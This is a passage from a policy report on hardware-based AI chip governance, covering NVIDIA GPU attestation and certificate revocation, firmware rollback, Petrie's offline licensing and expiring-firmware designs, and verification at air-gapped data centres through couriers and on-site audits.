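NVIDIA could discredit a release that lacks governance features by revoking the certificate behind that release's reference values. Step 5 would then fail for every chip running the release. NVIDIA tells users who see a revoked status that the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and that they must switch to an unrevoked version.

The GPU would still start, load its driver and compute, because secure boot does not use the reference values. "No longer usable" means only that people who rely on the check should stop trusting that version.

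Revocation has a large advantage over anti-rollback fuses, because it works without the operator installing an update. Once NVIDIA changes the status on its own server, chips anywhere in the world begin to fail attestation. There may be a short lag, because each answer from the revocation service stays valid for a period, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

NVIDIA could probably single out one release. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page of the internet standards body IETF, shows separate reference files for individual driver and VBIOS versions, and NVIDIA's compatibility matrix for Secure AI has a column for the status of these files. However, if NVIDIA signed several files with the same certificate, revoking that certificate would make all of them untrusted.

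A gentler option is for NVIDIA to put an old release on hold when the governance release comes out and revoke it a few months later, which would give honest operators the time they need to update. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what a verdict contains, already includes a warning for certificates on hold. Under the general standard for certificates, the issuer can lift a hold later.

Old releases can also fail attestation because the certificates expire, even if no one has decided to withdraw them. In that case, the common edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to update to a newer version. A release may also fail because NVIDIA has no reference values for it. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a prospective H200 buyer reports that the service had no file for one VBIOS version but had one for an apparently newer version.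 A verifier therefore needs to know the reason for a failure as well as the result.

NVIDIA can revoke the certificates of an individual GPU as well as those of a firmware release. If BIS told NVIDIA that a smuggler had diverted a particular chip, NVIDIA could revoke that chip's certificate, and a customer who checked it would learn that something was wrong. Revocation would not switch the chip off, but it would lower the chip's value to anyone who hoped to rent it to customers who check.

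### Whether the report shows the ratchet

A report showing that a chip runs current firmware does not show that the chip would reject older firmware. In the earlier example of chips A and B, release 1 has no licence check and release 2 has one. The operator of a third chip, C, installed release 2, but the chip's ratchet never rose, so it would still accept release 1. NVIDIA has withdrawn the reference values for release 1.

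| Chip | Firmware | Ratchet | Passes the check? | Can it run release 1 tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| B | Release 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| C | Release 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Chips A and C pass the same check. To tell them apart, a verifier would need the ratchet's value in the signed report, as Petrie recommends. He did not know whether existing reports included it, but hoped manufacturers could add a field for it if they did not.

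NVIDIA's verdict currently has 31 entries for each GPU, including the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. None of them gives the ratchet's value or the oldest firmware that the chip would accept. The measurements behind the verdict might still reflect the ratchet, since NVIDIA says that they cover hardware configuration but does not list the settings. Even so, a verifier that sees only the verdict could not tell chip A from chip C.

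Adding the field would probably take new firmware, which a refusing operator would not install. A verifier could reduce this problem by treating a report without the field as a failure. A vendor could also write the governance release so that it raises the ratchet before it signs any report, in which case a valid report from that release would imply that the ratchet had risen.

Until then, frequent unannounced checks are a partial substitute. If a verifier required an answer within five minutes, an operator who had rolled back the firmware could not restore the governance release in time, because flashing a GPU tray alone takes about 11 minutes. The operator could claim that the server was down for maintenance, but that excuse would become less believable after a few checks.

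### Signing keys tied to the firmware version

AMD handles part of this problem differently in its server processors. With SEV-SNP, AMD's confidential computing technology, a processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the security versions of its firmware. If the operator installs firmware with a lower security version, that firmware cannot derive the key for the higher version. AMD's certificate for each key lists the firmware security versions used to derive it.

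Version-bound keys help most when old firmware has a serious flaw. Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in release 2 to extract the signing key. If all releases shared one key, the attacker could forge a report that appeared to come from release 3. With version-bound keys, the attacker can forge reports only for release 2 and earlier, so a verifier can protect itself by requiring release 3.

NVIDIA's GPUs also link keys to firmware to some extent. According to Nertney, the H100 generates its attestation key at each full reset. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* says that the verifier checks whether a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that on BlueField-3, a network device, this identifier is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the firmware code. A hash distinguishes two releases but doesn't show which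 is newer, so the verifier has to look that up. With AMD's version numbers, the verifier can easily apply a rule such as "release 3 or later".

A version-bound key does not prevent rollback either. It shows which firmware signed a given report, but the operator may still be able to install an older version afterwards. The next report would then be signed with a different key, which would reveal the change only if somebody requested that report.

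### The Hopper memory repairs

An NVIDIA advisory describes genuine GPUs that failed attestation without any attack. Some Hopper GPUs have a repair mechanism that sets fuses to permanently disable a faulty memory channel. This happens during the tests that precede a return to the manufacturer, and the GPU then goes back into service.

Setting those fuses changed the measurements in the GPU's report. Drivers older than 550.127.05 did not recognise the repair as legitimate, so the verifier reported a mismatch. NVIDIA names five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends 550.127.05 or later. It also suggests customers show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the failure has a known cause.

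NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide says that if a mismatch persists with supported software in production mode, the user should stop using the system and find a replacement. Some customers who followed this general advice would have given up working GPUs that needed only a new driver.

This case suggests that regulators should not penalize failures automatically. Suppose, for illustration, that one GPU in 100 had such a repair. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, about 100 would fail, spread over as many as 8% of the eight-GPU servers. A regulator that treated every failure as evasion would accuse many honest operators. It could identify most of the honest operators by asking for the newer driver and a second report, since a repaired GPU would then pass and a GPU with withdrawn firmware would not.

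The repairs also show that fuses set after a sale can change a GPU's measurements. If the anti-rollback fuses do the same, a verifier might be able to detect the ratchet's position after all. But raising the ratchet could then make GPUs fail verification until NVIDIA updated the reference values, so NVIDIA would have to test this before asking thousands of customers to raise it.

### Who could demand the proof

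Cloud customers have the simplest reason to ask for proof of a chip's firmware. They want to know that a rented GPU is genuine and correctly configured before they send it confidential data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a check that combines a report from the GPU with one from Intel's processor, so a remote customer can verify the whole protected machine. If a customer refused old firmware, the cloud company would lose revenue, which it may value more than free repairs. Few customers have a reason to insist on governance features, but they would mostly ask for current firmware and get those features with it.

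A company that wants to run its model on another company's servers can encrypt the weights and leave the key with a separate service, which releases it only to machines that pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires whoever manages such a system to update the approved reference values after a firmware or driver change, before the service releases keys for production use. The service can also stop releasing keys in an emergency. If a model owner removed old firmware from the approved list, an operator still running it would lose access to the model the next time the machine requested a key.

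This arrangement also deals with much of the rollback problem. An operator has to reset the server to activate older firmware, and the reset wipes the decrypted weights from memory. The machine must then request the key again, and its new report shows the old firmware.

But the same rule can delay an update. If an operator installs a governance release before the model owner has approved its reference values, the key service rejects the machine. A careful operator would wait for approval, and one with several model owners as customers would wait until all of them had approved.

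Insurers could also ask for reports, for instance before covering a data centre against theft of its customers' data. Old firmware with known flaws makes such theft more likely, so insurers would have their own reason to charge more if a data centre runs it.

Export authorities have the strongest interest in governance firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that US chip controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip, and for what, after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place within about a year, and considers BIS, exporters and accredited outside auditors as candidates to carry them out. Any of these parties could collect attestation reports.

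Auditors would also need a list of the chips that should be reporting. Each report identifies one chip, so an operator cannot submit an up-to-date GPU's report in place of a missing GPU's. But an auditor who did not know how many GPUs the operator had bought would not notice that one was missing. A report also does not establish where the chip is, so a diverted chip with current firmware would pass.

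### Operators who serve only themselves

An operator that uses its own chips for its own work can ignore a failed check, because nobody else is expecting the result. An AI developer that trains its own models in its own data centre is the operator, customer and model owner at once, and the people who use its chatbot never see a report on the GPUs.

According to NVIDIA's release notes, the driver accepts no work in the full version of confidential computing mode until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. The attestation software normally sets this bit after a successful check, but users can also set it by hand. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a stricter restriction, in which the GPU withholds its encryption keys until attestation succeeds. An operator with no outside customers can avoid both restrictions by leaving confidential computing off.

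A government could still order the operator to submit reports, and a vendor could require them before selling it more chips. An operator holding diverted chips would probably not comply with either demand. It would also have reason to avoid NVIDIA's cloud verifier, which would receive the chip's identity along with an IP address.

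## Licences and firmware that expire

Expiry would stop an operator from ignoring a failed attestation. If a chip's permission to compute runs out after a few weeks, the operator has to fetch a new licence or install a new release to keep it working, whereas a chip with ordinary firmware keeps working without either.

Expiry also works where a command to switch off would not. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and off the internet.

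Researchers have designed two versions, but neither is a product yet. In offline licensing, a regulator signs a small file that lets one chip compute for a limited time. With an update lifetime, the firmware itself expires and the operator has to replace it with a newer release. O'Gara and colleagues treat licensing as something governments may choose in future, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) claims only that firmware licences on current chips "may be possible". However, CNAS's January 2024 report on governable chips compares the general idea to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and mentions that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind.

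### How Petrie's licence works

In the firmware design that Petrie published in 2024, the chip looks for a licence at start-up, once secure boot has checked the firmware. It makes four checks:

| Part of the licence | Check | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | It matches the chip's own ID | One licence running thousands of chips |
| Licence ID | It is higher than any the chip has used | Using a licence twice |
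| Allowance, in clock cycles | It is reasonable, for example not negative | Errors from a nonsensical allowance |
| Signature | It matches the regulator's public key | Forged licences |

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an operator cannot swap in a different key without breaking the manufacturer's signature.

If the chip finds no valid licence, it sends an error message with a licence request and does no computing until a valid licence arrives. If it finds a valid licence, it stores the licence ID in protected memory, adds the allowance to a meter, and then works normally. Because the chip stores the ID first, an operator cannot reuse a licence by cutting the power halfway through this process.

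The meter counts down with each clock cycle, the basic tick that paces the chip's work. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Petrie wants chips to store several licences so that a job need not stop when one runs out. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. He only wants to switch chips on or off, so the meter does not need to detect what they compute.

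His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. He does not give a clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

At 1.2 GHz the same licence would last 9.6 days, so a licence measured in cycles has no fixed end date.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes licensing a chip for a set number of arithmetic operations, then shutting it down or severely slowing it once it has used them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. These may be suitable for metering, but the chip would need additional logic to compare the counts with a licence.

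An operator could attack the meter, for example by tampering with its signal wires, or look for a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison with the allowance. Petrie suggests comparing several readings and discarding the rest of the licence if they are inconsistent. He would also tie the comparison to operations that happen often and are hard to disable. How well this works depends on details of the chips that manufacturers do not publish. A faulty sensor could also cause an honest operator to lose the rest of a licence.

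Another drawback, which honest operators would notice more often, is that a chip loses the rest of its licence when it loses power. An operator who installs a GPU tray update and cold-resets the server three days into the sample licence could lose the remaining 3.8 days, which gives operators a small new reason to delay updates.

### Recording used licences

Without a reliable record of used licences, an operator could reuse one licence file to run a chip indefinitely. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for the record because an operator can copy its contents before using a licence and write them back afterwards. Signing the record does not prevent this, since the old copy also has a valid signature.

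Petrie therefore suggests using spare one-way fuses, as the anti-rollback ratchet does. If they work like tally marks, each licence permanently uses up one fuse. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, the shortest practical licence is

1,825 days ÷ 100 = 18.25 days.

That is about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles at 1.7 GHz. Sample licences of 6.8 days would use up all 100 fuses in about 22 months. The chip would then have to reject every new licence or start accepting old ones again.

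| Spare fuses | Shortest licence for a five-year life | Licences a year for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 182.5 days | 20,000 |
| 100 | 18.25 days | 200,000 |
| 300 | 6.1 days | 600,000 |

A program could request and install all these files, so the numbers in the last column are less of a problem than the licence lengths. If each chip has only ten spare fuses, a regulator that stopped issuing licences might have to wait six months for the last chips to halt.

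Restarts make the fuses run out sooner. If a server loses power once a month, an 18.25-day licence covers the first part of the month, and the operator needs another for the remaining 12 days or so. The chip then uses two fuses a month, and 100 fuses last 50 months instead of 60. With 31-day licences, it would use only one a month.

Petrie proposes that a chip without suitable memory generate a request containing random data each time it starts. The regulator signs the request, and the chip accepts only the answer to that request. This needs no fuses and makes it much harder to save licences for later. But the operator needs an answer from the regulator after every restart, and a power cut during an outage at the regulator could leave a whole data centre idle.

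Petrie's later hardware design uses the same idea. It puts thousands of small circuits in each new chip, and each circuit blocks an essential operation unless it has a recent licence. A version that counts licences instead of generating random numbers would need about 2,000 one-time-programmable bits for daily licences over five years. Designers can include that many in a new chip but cannot add them to an H100.

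### Update lifetimes

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would add a "guarantee processor" to each accelerator, in a tamper-protected enclosure, to check that the accelerator's work follows agreed rules. The rules are in firmware, and the rule-makers change them by releasing an update. Updates can be voluntary if the system only reports which rules a chip follows, but not if everyone has to follow the newest rules.

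Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each firmware release a lifetime, which the release itself specifies. A clock inside the device tracks this lifetime, and the device locks down if the operator has not installed a newer release by the end. Their usual example is three months, but the first releases might last only one month so that fixes for early bugs spread quickly. Lifetimes could become longer as the firmware matured, and shorter again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

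They also consider leaving out the lockdown. Operators would attest to their firmware version, and other states would retaliate against anyone who fell behind. If chips allowed rollback, a state could attest first and roll back afterwards. If chips prevented rollback, a state could quietly delay its own update until the others had installed theirs. The others could not roll back, so only the late state could break the new rules.

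Lifetimes limit the advantage of delaying an update but do not remove it. Suppose states A and B both install release 5 on 1 January, with a lifetime of 90 days. Release 6 comes out on 1 February and limits the size of training runs. A installs it the same day, while B waits until release 5 expires on 1 April. For 59 days, B can do training that A's chips no longer allow.

The two states could agree that the new limit takes effect only on 1 April, when release 5 has expired everywhere. That would require every copy of release 5 to expire on the same date. If the lifetime ran from the day of installation, B could install release 5 late on some of its chips and use it for longer.

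### Other ways to keep firmware current

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to use licences to enforce updates. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version that may use it, so an operator with older firmware has to update before the next licence will work. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new release for up to three months. This method fails if the old release has a flaw in the licence check, because the operator could then run the chip without a licence.

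Another option is for each release only to loosen the rules, so that operators would install it voluntarily. The first release would have to be strict, for example banning all large computations, and later releases would add exceptions. Aarne and Petrie can imagine this after a major AI incident, if governments agreed that the danger was real but did not know how large it was. However, nobody could force operators to install a security fix, so a flaw in the first release could remain unfixed indefinitely.

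A device could also fall back to a restricted mode instead of locking down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions, because requiring a licence for all use in effect creates a remote off-switch, which a law against kill switches might prohibit. A restricted mode would protect small users and make an expired release less disastrous. However, Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions. The limit is also difficult to choose, because a generous fallback leaves little for the rules to control and a strict one is hardly better than a lockdown. If the fallback mode had a security flaw, it could be fixed only on devices whose operators cooperated.

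### Chips that never take the first expiring release

Neither design affects an operator who never installs the first release that includes it, and the same is true of the anti-rollback ratchet. For example, a regulator cannot stop an H100 by withholding a licence if the chip still runs its original firmware, which does not check for one.

After the first installation, refusing a later release means losing the use of the chip, so a regulator has to persuade the operator only once. But operators can foresee this, and one who would accept a simple location check might refuse a release that makes every future month of computing depend on a regulator's signature.

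Manufacturers can avoid the problem on new chips by installing the expiring release at the factory, but old chips would remain important for some time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to take over, including 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a slower estimate for on-chip metering of arithmetic operations, with 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to deploy it widely enough.

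In the meantime, licensing would probably make chips without a licence check more valuable to anyone who could not get a licence. Smugglers would have more reason to seek out second-hand H100s, and owners who had refused the update could charge more for theirs. Aarne and Petrie accept that controlling older hardware outside their system is infeasible.

### Stockpiled and forwarded licences

An operator who expects trouble with the regulator can save licences for later. Suppose the regulator issues a year's supply at once to reduce paperwork, giving each chip 20 licence files that last 18.25 days each. If the regulator cut the operator off the next day, the chips could still run for a year.

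Petrie proposes issuing more licences only after attestation shows that the operator has used the earlier ones. Under his rule about licence IDs, a chip that uses its newest licence can no longer use any older ones, so a regulator could strengthen this check by asking for proof that each chip had started its latest licence. The governance firmware would have to include the used-licence record in its attestation reports.

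Operators could also save up computing time by leaving chips idle. Petrie and Aarne note this risk for any meter that counts cycles, and suggest requiring reports on how much the chips are used. A secure clock that measures calendar time avoids the problem, because the licence then runs out whether or not the chip is in use.

A diverted chip could also run on licences that someone else obtained for it. The sample licence identifies a chip but not its location, so a shell company could apply for licences as if the chips were still in its own data centre, then send the files to the chips' real location. It would have to keep lying to the regulator, and an inspection that found the chips missing would end the supply of licences. But a company that had already used shipping papers and a sham data centre to deceive inspectors may be willing to submit false applications too.

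To make this harder, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that chips could be required to report their location before a licence is renewed. Licensing would then depend on location verification, which is difficult to install on existing chips.

### Lost keys and failed issuers

For a lawful operator, the main danger is that licences stop arriving through no fault of its own. The regulator might lose its signing key, suffer a cyberattack or stop work during a political dispute. All the chips it licensed would then halt once their licences ran out. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would lose $480,000 in revenue a day.

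Petrie's later paper recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. It also recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences in by hand. In his firmware design, the regulator's public key is in the firmware, so NVIDIA could also sign a release containing a replacement key, as long as halted chips still accepted updates. The hardware version has its public keys wired into the chip, so nobody could replace them.

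A stolen key is harder to deal with. An operator with the key could sign its own licences and would have no reason to install the release that replaced the key. If the firmware also had a limited lifetime, it would expire however many licences the operator forged. The operator would then have to install a newer release, which would no longer accept the stolen key.

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them. The choice affects both theft and failure. Suppose each of three authorities has a 1% chance per year of becoming unable to sign and a separate 1% chance of losing its key to a thief, and that these events are independent:

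| Who must sign | Chance that licences stop | Chance that a thief can forge them |
|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 1% | 1% |
| All three authorities | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any one of the three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring signatures from two of three authorities is much safer than relying on one, both against refusal to sign and against theft. But the true risk is probably higher than the figures in the table, because governments could refuse to sign for the same political reason and thieves could use the same method against several authorities.

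The choice of signers also determines who has power over the chips. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. Petrie thinks manufacturers should not make the licensing decisions, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still distribute licences from their existing servers.

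Firmware releases that expire carry a similar risk. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approver, most likely a major state or group of states, has to sign each release. If they cannot agree on the next one, all the devices lock down when the current release expires. A state that had secretly found a way around the system on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to disable everyone else's.

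Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current release. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old release for its own data centres. If a majority is needed, two of three approvers could still withhold an extension to extract concessions from the third. Attestation could reveal chips still running the old release, but a state might claim that any missing chips had been lost in transit. Another idea is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot approve two conflicting releases. They leave the details to future research. They also mention that some people might welcome a veto, since frontier AI development would then need the consent of every major power.

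Longer licences, spare licences and grace periods protect lawful operators by giving them time, but they give the same time to an operator whose approval the regulator has withdrawn. With one 18.25-day licence in use and one in reserve, a lawful data centre can keep running through an outage of between 18 and 36 days, and a smuggler can keep using a diverted chip for just as long. A regulator could offer larger reserves to operators that pass inspections, but it would depend on inspectors to recognise a front company.

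### The nearest prototype

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public prototype of offline licensing or update lifetimes on a data-centre accelerator.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest working system, built for a small reprogrammable chip with its own processor. A hardware gate stands between the processor's software and an accelerator that multiplies matrices. A separate authority encrypts each approved job and gives it a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job, accepts only a number higher than any before, and marks the approval as used before starting the accelerator. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. The check added about ten microseconds to the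 start of each job.

These checks closely resemble those in Petrie's design, and the accelerator itself needed no changes. El-Hadedy also assumes that the accelerator's operating software may be hostile. But each approval covers a single job and never expires, and one pass through the language model requires 210 approvals.

The prototype also relies on someone trustworthy to control the gate's reset and configuration, because a reset erases the gate's key and its memory of past jobs. In a data centre, the operator can cut the power at any time. A licensing system for accelerators would therefore need a record that survives a restart, or a fresh exchange with the regulator each time the chip starts. El-Hadedy also excludes physical attacks, but an operator holding diverted chips would have years to attack the hardware.

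## Air-gapped data centres

Some accelerators never connect to the internet. An update, a licence or a revocation notice reaches them only if somebody carries it in, and nobody outside the site can see what the operator does with it. NVIDIA's *Air-Gapped Installations* also rules out connections to unsecured local networks, but the machines at such a site can still connect to each other in a large network.

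### Why operators isolate their chips

Classified work is the most obvious reason to air-gap a data centre. NVIDIA says in its instructions for installing Red Hat Linux on DGX servers that "tightly secured systems" must be air-gapped. AI developers may also want to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model anywhere, and the developer cannot get them back. Operators may also air-gap a data centre because national rules require them to keep data under the country's control.

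An operator worried about theft can restrict network access without a full air gap. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which is for companies that host someone else's proprietary model, denies broad internet access but allows a few connections, such as one to the service that releases decryption keys.

There appears to be no public estimate of how many accelerators run without any outside connection. The share is probably small, because companies that rent out GPUs or serve chatbots need a connection to reach their customers. But clusters that only train models have less need for one, and operators of classified sites have good reason not to publish figures.

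### Updates on a USB drive

NVIDIA documents two ways to update the software on an air-gapped DGX. The operator can download a complete disk image, copy it to removable media and reinstall the system. Or the operator can use a connected machine to copy the NVIDIA and Ubuntu software repositories, which can take up to 250 GB, to a drive, then plug the drive into the DGX, point the package manager at it and run an ordinary upgrade. The second method works only within one major release of the operating system.

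These instructions cover the operating system, CUDA and other host software. The firmware for the GPU tray comes in a separate package, which even operators with internet access download by hand and install with a local tool. An air gap therefore does not block an update that the operator wants.

An air gap prevents anyone but the operator from delivering an update or noticing that the operator has refused one. The loss of remote delivery changes little for GPU firmware, since NVIDIA's documented procedure has no remote step. The loss of detection matters more, because outsiders cannot distinguish an operator who has rejected a governance release from one who is waiting for the next delivery.

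Isolated operators also feel less pressure to update because fewer attackers can reach their machines. Bundling a security fix with a governance feature therefore gives them less incentive to install the package. The operator of the financial company's air-gapped site evidently had this in mind when asking on NVIDIA's forum whether the May driver update was mandatory there.

### Attestation with a local copy of NVIDIA's data

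To check a GPU's attestation report, a verifier needs NVIDIA's reference values and the revocation status of the certificates. The reference values are easy to bring into an air-gapped data centre. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows how to download them by hand as signed files, and NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* shows how to set the verifier to read them from a local folder.

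Revocation status is harder to check offline, because the same guide sets up that check with the address of an online service. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* confirms that the standard local verifier relies on NVIDIA's cloud for both kinds of data. For air-gapped sites, NVIDIA offers a separate product, Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of both on the customer's premises. According to *Customer-Managed Attestation*, customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it, so a holder of diverted chips is unlikely to get it.

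A local copy of the reference values is also less protected. NVIDIA's hosted service keeps the values outside the customer's systems, which NVIDIA counts as an advantage because an intruder in those systems might interfere with the values. NVIDIA's signature prevents anyone from forging the values in a local copy, but an operator can still keep an old copy that approves a release NVIDIA has since withdrawn.

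A check inside the site may satisfy its staff, but a regulator needs evidence from outside the operator's control. An NVIDIA command-line tool can save a GPU's evidence to a file for later checking. According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, whoever checks the file must supply the random value that the GPU used when it produced the evidence. A regulator could therefore send in a random value on a drive and get the signed evidence back the same way.

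A connected verifier can require an answer within five minutes, less time than it takes to flash a GPU tray. If a courier has to carry the request and the report, and the round trip takes a week, the operator has that week to install the governance release, produce the report and roll back. The report then shows only that the chip ran the right firmware at some point during the week. The report would be much stronger evidence if it also showed that the anti-rollback ratchet had risen.

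### Licences carried in by hand

A single drive can hold all the licences a large site needs. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, a courier visits every 90 days, and each licence lasts 18.25 days, as in the earlier example with 100 spare fuses. Each GPU needs five licences per visit, so the courier brings 50,000 files. At one kilobyte each, they would take up 50 MB.

However, each such delivery is a stockpile of licences. Petrie would like the regulator to issue a new licence only after seeing proof that the chip has used the previous one, but that would require much more frequent courier deliveries.

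Petrie's later hardware design has a different problem, because each chip needs the regulator's answer to new random numbers after every restart. Petrie suggests carrying the numbers and answers by hand only if the network fails, but an air-gapped site would have to do this every time. If the round trip took three days, a power cut across 10,000 GPUs would waste 720,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.44 million at $2 an hour. With the firmware design, the operator could load a spare licence and carry on.

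### How long a revocation goes unnoticed

Suppose the same courier brings new reference values and revocation data every 90 days. If NVIDIA revokes an old release just after the courier has collected the data, the site does not find out for almost 90 days. If revocations are equally likely on any day, the average delay is 45 days. Security checks on incoming media add to this. With a delivery interval of T days and q days of checks,

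longest delay = T + q, and average delay = T/2 + q.

Five days of checks would raise the figures to 95 and 50 days.

A connected verifier detects revocations much sooner than an isolated one. A sample response that NVIDIA publishes from its revocation service is valid for 24 hours. An isolated verifier has to accept older responses, or its checks would start to fail a day after the data left NVIDIA. GitHub similarly warns that people who verify software signatures offline will not know about any keys revoked since they last generated their file of trusted keys.

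| How revocation data arrives | Longest delay | Average delay | GPU-hours on 10,000 GPUs during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, each answer valid for 24 hours | 1 day | 12 hours | 240,000 |
| Weekly courier | 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.68 million |
| Courier every 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 7.2 million |
| Courier every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 21.6 million |

Licences have the same delay. If a regulator withdraws its approval just after a delivery, the chips can run for another 90 days, or 120 if the site also holds a 30-day reserve.

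A cooperative operator can do better than the table suggests, because NVIDIA or the regulator can telephone the site about an urgent revocation, but an operator that never loads the new revocation data can do much worse. It cannot ignore new licences in the same way, because its chips would stop without them. If each licence also specified the oldest firmware that could use it, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, a revoked release would stop working once the site had used up the licences it already held.

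A one-way link, often called a data diode, could shorten the delay without letting data leave the site. In a typical design, a fibre-optic cable has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot travel back. An inward link could deliver revocation data and licences every day, which would cut the 90-day delay to about one day. The regulator still would not know whether the operator had loaded them, because confirmation would have to travel outwards. A second, outward link could carry that confirmation, but the site would then effectively have a two-way connection.

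### Data that has to leave the site

Petrie estimates that his hardware design would need to send out about 10 kB of random numbers for an authorisation. He acknowledges that this may make operators worry about data theft, especially at air-gapped data centres.

Ten kilobytes is only a few pages of text, but it could hold more than 300 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a guard who inspected the outgoing file could not tell whether it contained hidden secrets. Stealing model weights this way would be slow. If the figure applies to each chip, 10,000 chips would send out 100 MB per authorisation, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 10,000 authorisations, or about 27 years at one a day. The more realistic danger is the theft of passwords, keys or short documents.

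Petrie requires that the security circuits be unable to secretly leak data, and proposes that auditors check the chip's design and examine samples of finished chips. A military operator may still not want to rely on someone else's audit.

His alternative version, which counts licences instead of generating random numbers, should avoid most of the problem. A regulator that knows a circuit's identity and its last count can work out the next number without querying the chip. In principle, nothing would have to leave the site after the chips were registered. The firmware design could work this way too, since its licences also use rising numbers, but the regulator would then receive no proof that the site had used its earlier licences.

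Governments have their own reasons to want some sites isolated. Chip controls are meant to keep powerful AI away from certain users, who would gain a great deal from stolen weights. A permanent connection for location checks or licences would give thieves another way in. An attacker who took over the licensing service could also use the connection to disable the chips. For a site that holds military secrets or a dangerous model, it seems reasonable to keep the air gap and pay for physical inspections instead.

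### Location checks without a network

Signal timing cannot work across an air gap, because the chip has to exchange messages with a server at a known location. A satellite link, which O'Gara and colleagues mention as an alternative to the internet, is also an outside connection. GPS does not solve the problem either. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that attackers can fake GPS signals and that data centre walls often block them.

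*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that enter a restricted mode if they cannot confirm their location with a trusted server. This rule would disable or slow down the chips at every legitimate air-gapped site. But if regulators exempted all isolated chips, smugglers could qualify by disconnecting their chips from the network. A safer exemption would cover only listed chips at a named site that inspectors could visit.

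An inspector could also bring a trusted server to the site, connect it to the internal network and time the chips' replies to its messages. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. This would expose an operator who relayed the messages to chips on another continent. But the chips would need firmware that answers such messages, and many secure sites would refuse to let a visitor plug in equipment.

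### On-site audits

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that periodic on-site audits would protect "offline deployments like air-gapped data centers". Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspections as highly effective at confirming where chips are, but also intrusive and expensive.

In one inspection procedure, the company first submits its inventory and a map of its racks. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is over 99% if 500 are missing, but only about 10% if 10 are.

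The records may be poor. BIS has figures for the chips exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but these do not show how many the customer has now. It requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports only from pre-approved data centres.

Serial numbers can also mislead inspectors. In the US smuggling case, the defendants allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives against those it submitted in advance, and to test that the equipment runs. For stronger proof, they suggest attestation of a powered-on chip. An inspector who brought a random value and current reference values could do this without an outside connection, and would also learn which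 firmware the chip was running. On an H100, the operator would first have to switch on confidential computing mode and reset the GPU.

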